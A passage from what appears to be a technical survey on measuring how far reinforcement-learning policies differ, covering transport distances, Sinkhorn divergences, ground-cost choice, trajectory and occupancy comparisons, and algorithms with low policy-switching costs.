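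The dual form also bounds how much harm a change of policy can add. If passengers' discomfort differs between actions by at most $L$ points for each km/h of difference in speed, then replacing the reference raises expected discomfort by at most $L\,W_1$. With $L=3$, the limit is 1.2 points for A and 12 for B. This bound covers only harms that change gradually between actions, whereas the ratio bound behind quantilizers covers every non-negative harm, however abruptly it changes. For example, if the reference always keeps a car's wheels one centimetre from the kerb on its right, a policy that always steers one centimetre further right hits the kerb every time, even though the $W_1$ distance between the two is only 0.01 metres.

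When actions have many dimensions, researchers often train a neural network, called a critic, to act as $g$. Zhu and colleagues warn that such a network is hard to keep within the 1-Lipschitz limit and can overfit small batches of data. A critic within the limit that is not optimal underestimates the distance, and one that breaks the limit can overestimate it.

### Bell-curve policies again

For two normal distributions on a line, $W_2$ has a closed form:

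$$W_2^2=(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_0)^2.$$

The best plan shifts the reference's curve to the new mean and stretches it to the new width. If the widths are equal, every action moves by the same amount. For $N(0,\sigma^2)$ and $N(1,\sigma^2)$ that amount is 1 km/h whatever $\sigma$ is, while the probability-based measures range over most of their possible values:

| $\sigma$ (km/h) | TV | KL | $W_2$ (km/h) |
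|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 50 | 1 |

Unlike KL, $W_2$ is also symmetric when only the spreads differ: for standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, it is 0.9 in both directions.

This constancy suits an operator who pays for each km/h of changed behaviour, but transport costs cannot replace KL or the largest ratio as a check on whether old data support a new policy. For example, a controller that jolts by 10 km/h once in a hundred decisions has a $W_1$ distance of only 0.1 km/h from a reference that never jolts, even though the reference's data contain no jolts.

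If the coordinates of a multidimensional action vary independently, their squared distances add up. Bettini and colleagues chose $W_2$ for their robot teams partly because this kind of formula needs only the parameters that the policy network already outputs. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Policy Distance for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that real policies may have other shapes, such as two peaks. In that case the formula can underestimate the true $W_2$ but never overestimate it, because the distance between bell curves with the same means and covariances is a lower bound, by a theorem cited in *Computational Optimal Transport*. For example, a policy that steers exactly one metre left or right of an obstacle, equally often, has the same mean and variance as $N(0,1)$, so the formula gives a distance of 0 between the two, although the true $W_2$ is about 0.64 metres.

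### Sinkhorn's algorithm

Without a closed form, someone has to solve the linear program, and Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, described the cost as prohibitive beyond a few hundred categories. His remedy was to reward couplings for being spread out. In the form now common, the problem becomes

$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\pi_0,\pi)=\min_\Gamma\Big\{\sum_{a,a'}c(a,a')\,\Gamma(a,a')+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\Gamma\,\Vert\,\pi_0\otimes\pi\big)\Big\},$$

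where $\pi_0\otimes\pi$ is the coupling that draws the two actions independently, and $\varepsilon>0$ sets how strongly the extra term pulls towards it. Exactly one coupling solves this problem, and Sinkhorn's algorithm finds it by rescaling a table, as *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) describes:

1. For every pair of actions, compute $K(a,a')=e^{-c(a,a')/\varepsilon}$. Cheap replacements get values near 1 and expensive ones values near 0.
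2. Multiply each row by whatever number makes it add up to $\pi_0(a)$.
3. Multiply each column by whatever number makes it add up to $\pi(a')$. This puts the rows slightly out again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns are both correct to within a chosen tolerance.

For policy A at $\varepsilon=1$, the resulting plan moves 0.407 of the probability mass from "no change" to 1 km/h and 0.007 back. This unnecessary exchange raises the ground cost from 0.40 to about 0.414.

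That waste remains even when the two policies are identical. When the reference is compared with itself at $\varepsilon=1$, the algorithm moves 0.038 from "no change" to 1 km/h and another 0.038 back. With the KL term included, the cost is 0.285, although the correct answer is zero. Lavenant, Luckhardt and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Riemannian geometry of Sinkhorn divergences* that the distribution with the lowest regularised cost from the reference is generally not the reference itself. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the coupling approaches independence, and the reference's cost from itself rises towards 1.035. A policy that never changes speed costs only 0.55 at any $\varepsilon$, because only one coupling between it and the reference exists. With a large enough $\varepsilon$, a penalty on this cost would push a policy that already matches the reference towards never changing speed.

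The *Sinkhorn divergence* corrects the bias by subtracting each policy's cost from itself:

$$S_\varepsilon(\pi_0,\pi)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\pi_0,\pi)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\pi_0,\pi_0)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(\pi,\pi).$$

The corrected Sinkhorn divergence is zero for identical policies and positive for different ones, provided the ground cost meets conditions that the usual distances satisfy. Zhu and colleagues note that much of the reinforcement-learning literature still uses the uncorrected cost. The name "Sinkhorn divergence" can refer to either version, and *Central limit theorems for entropy-regularized optimal transport on finite spaces* (2017) uses it for the uncorrected one.

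Removing the bias at zero does not restore the original distances. At $\varepsilon=1$ the Sinkhorn divergence is about 0.21 for A and 3.55 for B, against true values of 0.40 and 4.0. The regularisation blurs differences of about 1 km/h far more than differences of 10 km/h, so B appears 17 times as far away as A instead of 10.

The corrected quantity is also not a metric. When the ground cost is squared distance, its square root is the natural counterpart of $W_2$, but Lavenant and colleagues prove that this square root violates the triangle inequality. One of their counterexamples can be restated with three steering policies. The first goes straight ahead, the second steers one metre left or right with equal probability, and the third steers two metres left or right with equal probability. At $\varepsilon=1$, the distance is 0.814 from the first policy to the second and 1.004 from the second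 to the third, for a total of 1.818, but the direct distance from the first to the third is 1.911. An operator who added up the recorded steps to bound the total departure would get a bound about 5 per cent too low. Under $W_2$, both steps are 1 and the direct distance is 2. Lavenant and colleagues construct a metric from the divergence by measuring the lengths of paths between distributions, and *Approximation and computation of the geodesic Sinkhorn distance* (2026) continues that work.

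### The price of computing and estimating

Zhu and colleagues estimate that an exact solution for $N$ actions takes on the order of $N^3\log N$ operations, and one round of Sinkhorn's algorithm on the order of $N^2$. For 1,000 actions, that is billions of operations for the exact solution and about a million per round. One bound they cite on the number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error quadruples the bound. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration*, proved that the total number of operations is nearly proportional to the size of the cost table. But the table itself has $N^2$ entries, or 2.5 billion for 50,000 actions, whereas KL needs only one pass over the list of actions. Comparing two policies also requires solving the transport problem again in every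 state the comparison covers.

A small $\varepsilon$ brings the answer closer to true transport but makes the algorithm slower and more prone to numerical error. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the entry of $K$ for two actions that differ by 10 km/h is $e^{-1000}$, which 64-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the algorithm cannot move probability directly between them. Working with logarithms avoids the rounding. Zhu and colleagues advise setting $\varepsilon$ in proportion to a typical ground cost, such as the median over a batch.

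If a policy's probabilities for a short list of actions are known, the only error in computing $W_1$ is numerical. If an analyst has only a record of actions, chance differences between samples also count as distance. For example, the expected $W_1$ between two independent samples of 100 actions from the speed controller's reference policy is about 0.25, more than half the true distance from the reference to policy A. A few extra jolts in one sample can produce a distance this large, because jolts are far from the other actions. For a fixed, finite list of actions, this error shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the sample size.

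Transport costs are much harder to estimate from samples when actions are continuous and have many dimensions. Suppose a policy's actions are spread evenly over a cube with $d$ dimensions, and an analyst approximates the policy by $n$ sampled actions. Any coupling must move the probability in every part of the cube to one of the samples. The region within distance $r$ of some sample has a volume of at most a constant times $n\,r^d$, so most of the cube is further from every sample than a constant times $n^{-1/d}$, and the error in $W_1$ cannot shrink faster than that. To halve this minimum error, the analyst needs $2^d$ times as many samples, which is 128 times as many for a robot arm with seven joints and about a million times as many for a body with 20.

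Entropic regularisation makes the transport cost considerably easier to estimate, as Lavenant and colleagues note. The sliced Wasserstein distance instead projects the actions onto many lines, computes the distance along each line, which is easy in one dimension, and averages the results. Both methods simplify estimation by replacing the original transport cost with a different quantity.

### Where the ground cost comes from

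The discussion so far has taken the ground cost as given, as mathematical work usually does. *Wasserstein Formulation of Reinforcement Learning* (Dus, 2026), for example, starts with an action space that already has a distance and builds the geometry of policies on it. In practice someone has to choose that distance, and the resulting transport cost can be no better than the choice.

Hu and colleagues give an example of a bad ground cost. An agent has five actions, numbered 1 to 5 in no particular order. One policy always takes action 1, a second always takes action 4, and a third always takes action 5. If the ground cost is the difference between the numbers, $W_1$ is 3 between the first and second policies and 1 between the second and third. Nothing about the behaviour justifies the factor of three, and swapping the labels of actions 1 and 5 would swap the two distances. The Hellinger distance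 is 1 for both pairs under either labelling. f-divergences avoid this mistake because renaming the actions leaves them unchanged, which is also why they cannot separate A from B. When nobody knows which actions resemble each other, a ground cost of 1 for every replacement is the reasonable choice, and $W_1$ then equals total variation.

Hand-made costs are the easiest to inspect, because an engineer can state them in physical units and defend each number. They are harder to define when an action combines quantities with different units, such as steering in degrees and acceleration in metres per second squared. A plain distance adds these unlike quantities, and switching from degrees to radians would shrink the steering part by a factor of about 57. Zhu and colleagues recommend rescaling such quantities before combining them, and weighting directions of change by how much they matter for the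 task. The right weights may also vary by state, since a sudden 10 km/h change in speed matters less on an empty motorway than in a car park.

Embedding-based costs replace the engineer's list with a neural network that maps each action, state or stretch of behaviour to a point, and the cost is the distance between points. This makes transport feasible for camera images and for words in a language model, where nobody could write out a cost for every pair. The distance reflects whatever the network learned from its own training task. Zhu and colleagues describe one embedding in which the distance between two states estimates the number of steps from one to the other, which an engineer can check. They also warn that performance can fall when the policy reaches situations unlike those in the embedding's training data, even if the network stays fixed. If the network maps two different actions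 to the same point, the cost of exchanging them is zero, so two different policies can be at distance zero.

Hu and colleagues learn the representation from the policies themselves. An encoder network turns an observation and a policy's action distribution into a bell curve in an abstract space, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the action distribution from samples of that curve. The distance between two policies is the distance between their curves, accumulated over observations. In a test with 15 simulated agents, each of which had to move to the landmark of its own colour, agents of the same colour were less than 1.1 apart. The method works for actions of any type and does not need them to be numbered in a meaningful way. But its training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not require placing actions with similar effects close together, and Hu and colleagues say that the meaning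 of each dimension is not their concern. Agreement with a known grouping is not enough to justify using the distance as a switching cost, which also requires that a distance of 2 represent twice as much change as a distance of 1.

Other methods adjust the transport cost during training. In Sinkhorn Imitation Learning, Zhu and colleagues train the features to make the learner and the expert look as far apart as possible. This gives the learner a strong signal, but because the cost keeps changing, distances from early in training are not comparable with later ones.

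Some evidence suggests that the choice of cost can matter more than the transport calculation. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which simple proximity measures matched optimal transport on broad benchmarks for labelling data with rewards. They conclude that many papers gain as much from how they design the representation as from transport, and list experiments that separate the two as an open problem.

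Even in the speed example, the result depends largely on the choice of ground cost. Policy B came out ten times as far from the reference as policy A because the ground cost made a change of 10 km/h count ten times as much as a change of 1 km/h. With squared differences, the ratio of total costs is about 98. That ratio might better reflect the effect on passengers who barely notice a change of 1 km/h but fall over at 10 km/h, although neither formula was based on passengers' reports.

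Whoever chooses the transport cost should therefore have to justify it to the people who bear it. An operator could use passengers' ratings, maintenance bills or accident records as evidence. A developer who chooses the cost after seeing the new policy may be tempted to pick one that makes the departure look small, which is possible for almost any departure. Fixing the cost in advance removes this temptation, and trying several plausible costs shows how much the result depends on the choice. Suppose that a third candidate moves 0.05 of the probability from "no change" to 10 km/h, while policy A moves 0.40 to 1 km/h. An operator can ask passengers how much worse the larger change is. If it is more than eight times as bad as the smaller one, the third candidate is further from the reference than policy A, and if it is less than eight times as bad, the third candidate is closer.

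## From single states to a whole policy

The ways of combining state-by-state measures into one number can disagree by a factor of 100.

### Which states count

Suppose a delivery van's controller decides at each step on the main road whether to carry on or turn into a depot yard. The reference policy turns into the yard with probability 0.01. Once there, the van drives forwards and is back on the main road one step later. A new policy never turns into the yard, but would always reverse if the van were there. TV between the two policies is 0.01 on the main road and 1 in the yard.

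| How to combine the two values | Departure |
|---|---|
| Maximum over states | 1 |
| Average over a fixed set containing each state once | 0.505 |
| Average over the states the reference visits | 0.020 |
| Average over the states the new policy visits | 0.010 |

The reference policy spends about 1 per cent of its steps in the yard, and those steps account for half of the third figure. The new policy never enters the yard, so the yard contributes nothing to the fourth figure.

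The maximum is the right choice for someone who needs a guarantee in every state, including those the van reaches only when a road closure diverts it into the yard. But it is the hardest to compute, because nobody can check every state of a large system. The result can also be determined by a state that never occurs in practice.

An operator can calculate the average over the reference's states from existing records, before the new policy has run. But those records don't cover places that only the new policy would go. If the new policy were the one that turned off, this average would be 0.01 and would not reflect what happens in the yard. To find that out, the operator has to run the new policy, at least in a simulator.

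Evaluating many policies on the same fixed set of states makes them comparable. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) compares 100 simulated teammates in pairs, by the share of states in which the two choose different actions. The states come from games in which one player follows a fixed random policy and the teammates take turns as the other player. In *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019) let the user choose a "probe" distribution over states, so that a distance of zero means that two policies agree on the states the user cares about. However, a fixed set may include states that were absent from a policy's training, where its output may be arbitrary, a problem that Bettini and colleagues raise about randomly sampled states.

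### How differences add up over a run

A per-step average does not account for the length of the task. On the main road the two van controllers differ by only 0.01 per decision, but the chance that the reference makes 100 decisions without turning off is $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$. In the other 63 per cent of runs it turns off at least once, which the new policy never does, so the TV between the two distributions over 100-step runs is 0.63.

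If two policies have a TV of 0.01 in every state, the TV between their 100-step runs is at most 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63. This is because a coupling can make their actions match 99 per cent of the time at each step, and both runs can stay in the same state as long as the actions have matched. The total can be far smaller. For example, one policy might go left with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51, in a task where the choice doesn't affect the next state. The TV per step is again 0.01, but over 100 steps it reaches only about 0.08, because either policy could easily have produced almost any given record of actions.

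KL distinguishes the two cases, because it adds up exactly. The probability of a whole run, or trajectory, $\tau$ is a product, which *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses to compare trajectory distributions:

$$P_\pi(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Both policies act in the same environment, so the starting and transition probabilities cancel in the ratio $P_\pi(\tau)/P_{\pi_0}(\tau)$. Only the ratios of action probabilities remain. Taking the logarithm turns their product into a sum, and averaging over the runs of $\pi$ gives the chain rule:

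$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\Vert P_{\pi_0})=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\Vert\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

For the van, each step contributes $\ln(1/0.99)\approx0.01005$, so 100 steps add up to about 1.005 nats. For the left-or-right policies, the total is 0.02. An engineer can estimate the sum from runs of $\pi$ and the two policies' action probabilities, without a model of the environment.

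The chain rule covers only the states that the first-named policy visits, so this measure also omits the new policy's behaviour in the yard. Reversing the order makes KL infinite, because the reference sometimes turns off and the new policy never does.

### Comparing where policies go

State-by-state comparison can miss the consequences of an action. Suppose two controllers differ only at the first junction, where one always turns left and the other always turns right, and each then follows the road it is on. With $\gamma=0.99$, the junction accounts for 1 per cent of discounted time, so the average TV is 0.01. But their occupancy measures share no state-action pairs, so the TV between those measures is 1. In general, TV between occupancy measures is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average TV over the states that either policy visits, and this example reaches that bound.

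Optimal transport can also register whether the two roads are ten metres or ten kilometres apart. Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Exploration in RL*, use a bound that connects this distance to returns. If the reward changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between state-action pairs, then

$$\lvert J(\pi)-J(\pi')\rvert\le\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,W_1(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi'}).$$

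With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward that changes by at most 0.1 per metre, policies whose occupancy measures are 2 metres apart have returns that differ by at most 20. Policies with equal returns can still be far apart.

*AutoQD* (2025) notes that, under standard assumptions, each memoryless policy has its own occupancy measure. Dividing $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ by its total over all actions in state $s$ gives the policy's action probabilities there, provided the policy visits $s$. The new van policy never visits the yard, so its action probabilities there can't be recovered from its occupancy measure.

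Occupancy also discards the order of events. For example, two guards might patrol rooms A and B. The first tosses a coin at every step to choose the next room. The second repeats the cycle A, A, B, B from a random starting point, which requires some memory. Each guard spends a quarter of the time in each combination of current room and next room, so their occupancy measures are identical. Yet a burglar who watched for a few minutes could predict the second guard's movements but not the first's.

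### Pairing runs in time

Comparing whole runs restores the order of the states. The ground cost between two runs can be the discounted sum $\sum_t\gamma^t c(x_t,y_t)$, where $x_t$ and $y_t$ are their states at step $t$. The result depends on which runs are paired. *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026), which measures the largest gap between two runs, pairs runs generated with independent randomness. This pairing is simple to simulate, but it usually gives a stochastic policy a positive distance from itself.

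Choosing the pairing with the smallest distance removes that defect but introduces another, because the pairing can use hindsight, matching runs by what happens later in them. Suppose two vans approach a fork whose branches soon lie 20 metres apart, and each van takes either branch equally often. The first drifts half a metre towards its branch one step before the fork, while the second drives straight and chooses at the fork. The pairing matches runs that end on the same branch, so the total distance up to the fork is only 0.5 metres, ignoring discounting. Yet only the first van gives a cyclist behind it any warning of which branch it will take.

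In a *bicausal* coupling, neither process can "peek at the other's future", as *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) puts it. When the first van drifts, the second still has an even chance of taking either branch, so they end up on different branches half the time. The cost rises to $0.5+0.5\times20=10.5$ metres.

According to the same paper, Moulos proved that the cheapest bicausal coupling need only consider the current pair of states. The distance then obeys a recursion like the one for the value of a policy:

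$$D(x,y)=c(x,y)+\gamma\min_{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim\Gamma}\big[D(x',y')\big],$$

where $\Gamma$ ranges over the couplings of the two next-state distributions. If being in different rooms costs 1, the two guards incur that cost on half of all steps after the first, however a bicausal coupling pairs them. The price of this extra information is a calculation over pairs of states, which requires the transition probabilities or, as in *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* (2025), samples from both processes.

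### Average distances in robot teams

System Neural Diversity, from Bettini and colleagues, takes the simpler approach of averaging over visited states. The researchers run the team and collect the set $B$ of observations that all its robots receive. They feed each observation to the policies of robots $i$ and $j$, and average the $W_2$ distance between the resulting action distributions:

$$d(i,j)=\frac1{|B|}\sum_{o\in B}W_2\big(\pi_i(\cdot\mid o),\pi_j(\cdot\mid o)\big).$$

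The diversity of the team is the mean of $d(i,j)$ over all pairs. Observations from actual runs are likely to resemble those seen in training, but they vary from run to run, so the researchers use several runs. For discrete actions, *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) replaces $W_2$ with TV.

In a navigation task where every robot had its own goal, diversity was 1.51 for two robots and 1.43 for eight. When the robots shared two goals, diversity fell from 1.49 for two robots to 0.81 for eight. It fell because diversity is averaged over pairs, and with eight robots only 16 of the 28 pairs have different goals, so one would expect $1.49\times16/28\approx0.85$. For the same reason, a single unusual robot hardly affects the average of a large team.

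The measure can detect differences that don't show up in returns. In one task, two linked robots had to carry an off-centre load through a gap. Teams with one shared policy and teams with separate policies both reached the maximum reward, but the separate policies were much more diverse and more robust to noise added to the observations.

Averaging over time can also hide a difference that matters. In another task, a small robot and a large one, joined by a rod, had to line up with a small gap and a large one to pass through. They never succeeded with a shared policy but did with separate policies. The measured diversity of the separate policies still fell during training, because the robots needed to act differently only while lining up and learned to act alike for the rest of the run.

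In a follow-up paper, *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024), Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok set the diversity of simulated football teams directly. Each player's policy was a shared part plus an individual deviation, and they rescaled the deviations until the team reached a target diversity. With two players a side and no kicking, a target of 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. When players could kick, which gave them more kinds of action, the best target was 0.75. A value of 0.2 therefore has no fixed meaning across tasks. In five-a-side matches without kicking, the best team trained at 0.2 beat the best team of identical players in 50.6 per cent of 10,000 games.

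System Neural Diversity requires all agents to have the same observation and action spaces. The multi-agent policy distance of Hu and colleagues relaxes this requirement by comparing the learned representations of decisions described earlier. In their test with landmarks, agents of different colours were more than 2.1 apart, while agents of the same colour were less than 1.1 apart. The gap persisted when the researchers shuffled the entries of the agents' observations. Training the encoder and computing the distances required only 100 steps of data.

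A customised version trains the decoder to predict a chosen outcome instead of the action. When the outcome was an agent's distance from one particular landmark at the next step, agents of different colours were about three times as far apart as agents of the same colour. When the outcome for the same policies was the distance from the agent's own landmark, every pair was less than 0.01 apart. An operator could use this version to ignore differences that don't matter, but it also ignores any side effect that the chosen outcome leaves out.

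Both constructions compare decisions at one observation at a time, without accounting for where those decisions lead. Under either one, two robots that take different paths at the first junction but make the same decisions everywhere else would count as almost identical.

### Summaries of whole runs

Pacchiano and colleagues address that problem with a *behaviour embedding*, a function that maps each run to a point. The point might be the run's final state, its list of actions, its total reward or the number of visits to each state. A policy therefore gives a distribution over points, and the distance between two policies is an entropy-regularised transport cost between their distributions.

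Abdullah, Pacchiano and Draief (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning*, prefer transport because, unlike KL and TV, it takes account of how alike two runs are. The same reason favoured transport for the speed controller's actions. KL is also difficult to use in practice because many runs can map to the same point, which generally makes the probability of a point hard to calculate.

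Abdullah and colleagues tested the idea on a hilly grid of 70 cells, summarising each run by the share of its steps spent in each cell. Learners rewarded for matching the best route's summary closely often found a nearly optimal policy, while learners without that reward often failed to find one. Because the researchers supplied the best route in advance, the experiment shows that the distance can steer a policy towards known behaviour, but not how well it helps to discover good behaviour.

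Pacchiano and colleagues also used the distance to push policies away from earlier ones. In two simulated tasks, a wall blocked the direct path to a goal, so moving straight ahead earned rewards at first but led to a dead end. They summarised each run by its final state in one task and by its remaining reward at each step in the other. Their method was the only one tested that reached the goal in both tasks.

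The choice of summary determines which differences the distance ignores. If the summary is the final state, a van that runs every red light is at distance zero from a careful one that parks in the same place. Visit counts would show a difference in route but not in the order of events. A list of actions keeps the order but omits the states in which the agent took them.

### The length of a learning path

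Nkhumise and colleagues apply transport to a whole training process. They define the effort of an update as the $W_1$ distance between the occupancy measures before and after it. For policies $\pi_0,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$, where here $\pi_0$ is the initial policy and $\pi_N$ the optimal one, the *Effort of Sequential Learning* is the length of the path divided by the direct distance:

$$\eta=\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}W_1(\rho_{\pi_k},\rho_{\pi_{k+1}})}{W_1(\rho_{\pi_0},\rho_{\pi_N})}\ \ge\ 1.$$

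The reported value averages this ratio over training runs. A second index, the Optimal Movement Ratio, is the share of the path length made up of updates that bring the policy closer to the optimal one. The researchers tested seven learners over 40 runs on a five-by-five grid with frequent rewards, and the table gives averages for five of those learners.

| Learner | Effort of Sequential Learning | Optimal Movement Ratio | Updates needed |
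|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with random actions | 6.3 | 0.61 | 672 |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | 9.3 | 0.58 | 980 |
| DQN | 12.4 | 0.54 | 161 |
| PSRL, which samples plausible models of the task | 23.2 | 0.52 | 34 |
| UCRL2, which favours uncertain actions | 47.2 | 0.49 | 61 |

PSRL needed the fewest updates but travelled more than twice as far as SAC, relative to the direct distance, so the number of updates is a poor guide to how much behaviour changes during learning. When moves on the grid had random results, the order changed, and PSRL travelled 55 times the direct distance while SAC travelled 445 times. In Mountain Car, a task with continuous states and actions, SAC travelled 1,619 times the direct distance and another learner, DDPG, 1,881 times. Only about half of that movement reduced the distance to the optimal policy.

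A short path does not imply fast learning. The learner that acted at random had the lowest effort on the simple grid, partly because its policy stayed the same for long periods until it found better actions. Neither index uses rewards, so a detour through harmless policies counts the same as an equally long one through dangerous policies. Because each distance compares occupancy measures, reordering events without changing their frequencies counts as zero effort.

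Both indices also require the optimal policy. If training ends at a different policy, the researchers use that final policy instead. On the grid with random results, this substitution raised the effort of all four learners tested but did not change their ranking.

The largest values need particular caution. The researchers estimate each distance from sampled runs, so chance differences count as distance, as they do in comparisons of sampled actions, and these errors add up over thousands of updates. The researchers' bound on the expected error in path length grows in proportion to the number of updates, and Mountain Car took more than 22,000. Pure sampling noise would also make about half of the apparent movement point towards the optimum. Sampling more runs per policy reduces the error, but halving the main part of the bound takes four times as many runs.

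## Switching costs when a learner changes policy repeatedly

The effort index of Nkhumise and colleagues measures how far a policy moves during training, but the learner isn't penalized for that movement. In many applications, though, changing the policy takes considerable time or work. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (Qiao, Yin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a recommendation system that collects millions of data points in minutes, although deploying a new policy often takes weeks. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2019) points out that in medicine, experts must approve every new treatment policy before it can collect data. In such settings, a learner should change its policy as rarely as it can without learning much more slowly.

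### Counting the changes

Suppose that a learner runs $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, in a task with $S$ states and $A$ actions, and follows policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. The policy may treat the same state differently at different steps, so it consists of $HS$ rules, one for each combination of a step $h$ and a state $s$. The *global switching cost* is the number of times the policy changes. The *local switching cost* is the number of rules that change, added up over all the changes of policy:

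$$N_{\mathrm{gl}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\mathbf 1\{\pi_k\neq\pi_{k+1}\},\qquad N_{\mathrm{loc}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{h,s}\mathbf 1\{\pi_k^h(\cdot\mid s)\neq\pi_{k+1}^h(\cdot\mid s)\}.$$

Every change of policy alters at least one rule and at most all $HS$ of them, so

$$N_{\mathrm{gl}}\le N_{\mathrm{loc}}\le HS\,N_{\mathrm{gl}}.$$

With 100 states and 10 steps, a policy has 1,000 rules, one for each state at each step. Twenty updates that each change three rules have a global cost of 20 and a local cost of 60. If each update changed every rule, the global cost would still be 20, but the local cost would be 20,000.

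Gao, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *A Provably Efficient Algorithm for Linear Markov Decision Process*, prefer the global count for medicine, where changing one part of a policy costs about as much as changing all of it. The local count suits settings where each rule change has a separate cost.

### How few changes are enough

The usual measure of a learner's performance during learning is its *regret*, the total return it loses by not following the best policy from the start. For good algorithms, regret grows with the square root of the total number of steps, $T=KH$, so running four times as long doubles the total loss and halves the average loss per step. Ordinary algorithms achieve this by updating the policy after every episode, and the question is how many of those updates they could skip.

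The table gives upper bounds for three algorithms that switch policies rarely and for a more recent one from *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2025). All the bounds omit constant factors, and those in the regret column also omit logarithmic factors.

| Work | Regret | Number of changes | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
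| Bai and colleagues | $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ | $H^3SA\log(K/A)$ | local |
| Gao and colleagues | $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ | $dH\log K$ | global |
| Qiao and colleagues | $\sqrt{H^4S^2AT}$ | $HSA\log\log T$ | global |
| Zhang and colleagues | $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ | $H^3SA\log\frac{T}{HSA}$ | global |

Bai and colleagues' learner keeps two sets of Q-value estimates. It updates one set after every episode but chooses its actions from the other, which it refreshes less often. It refreshes the estimate for each action in each state after every visit at first, and later only when the number of visits has grown by a fixed percentage. In a 10-step task, that percentage is about 0.45%, and an action tried a million times in the same state and step triggers about 2,500 refreshes. The regret bound is the same as for the version that refreshes after every visit.

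Gao and colleagues study tasks with too many states to list. They describe each state-action pair by $d$ numbers, called features, and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. Their learner changes its policy only when its information about some combination of features has doubled since the last change. Neither the bound on regret nor the bound on the number of policy changes depends on the number of states.

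The algorithm of Qiao and colleagues starts with every deterministic policy as a candidate. In each stage, it collects data and then eliminates the policies that are clearly worse than the best. The stages lengthen so quickly that four are enough for a million episodes and five for a trillion. Their schedule is also fixed in advance, whereas the learner of Bai and colleagues has to monitor every episode to know when to switch. The algorithm is hard to compute because it has so many candidates. With 10 states, 5 steps and 2 actions, there are already $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$.

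This number of switches is close to the minimum. Qiao and colleagues prove that any algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ needs on the order of $HSA\log\log T$ global switches, and that even an algorithm whose average regret only tends to zero needs on the order of $HSA$. Their regret bound was not optimal, but according to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), later work achieved the optimal order with equally few batches of data.

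Zhang and colleagues achieve the best possible order of regret with a method that does not list policies. An earlier method had the same regret and logarithmic switching, but its guarantee held only after a number of steps proportional to the sixth power of the number of states. For the new method, that number is proportional to the number of states, though it still contains $H^{10}$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. The constant in a logarithmic bound can also be large. For 100 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, their bound allows about 18 million policy changes in the first 100 million episodes, but only about 38 million in the first trillion.

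Practical algorithms do not yet match this theory. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), researchers are working on reusing data more between policy changes, but current algorithms still switch policies almost as often as they collect data.

### What the counts leave out

Ma and colleagues criticize both counts for ignoring the size of a change. Suppose an update to the speed controller moves 0.004 of the probability in one state from "no change" to a change of 1 km/h. This adds 1 to the global count and 1 to the local count, the same as an update that makes the controller change the speed by 10 km/h every time it meets that state.

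The problem is worse for stochastic policies than for the deterministic ones these algorithms use. A single gradient step on a neural network usually changes the action probabilities slightly in nearly every state. Both counts are then close to their maximum, even if the change is too small for a passenger to notice.

### Paying by distance

An alternative is to charge $c(a,a')$ for moving from action $a$ to action $a'$, so that a small move costs less than a large one. Borodin, Linial and Saks introduced a general model of such costs, the *metrical task system*, in 1992. The system has $n$ possible settings, and a metric $d$ gives the cost of moving between any two. At each time step, the algorithm sees what each setting would cost to run, chooses a setting $x_t$ and pays

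$$d(x_{t-1},x_t)+c_t(x_t),$$

where $c_t(x_t)$ is the running cost. It does not know the running costs of later steps.

Cosson and Massoulié (2024), in *Barely Random Algorithms and Collective Metrical Task Systems*, give the example of a computer that can be on, asleep or off. Switching between asleep and off costs 5 each way, and an idle computer uses 0.5 per step when asleep and nothing when off. Turning it off therefore lowers the total cost only if it stays idle for more than 20 steps, and the length of the idle period is not known in advance.

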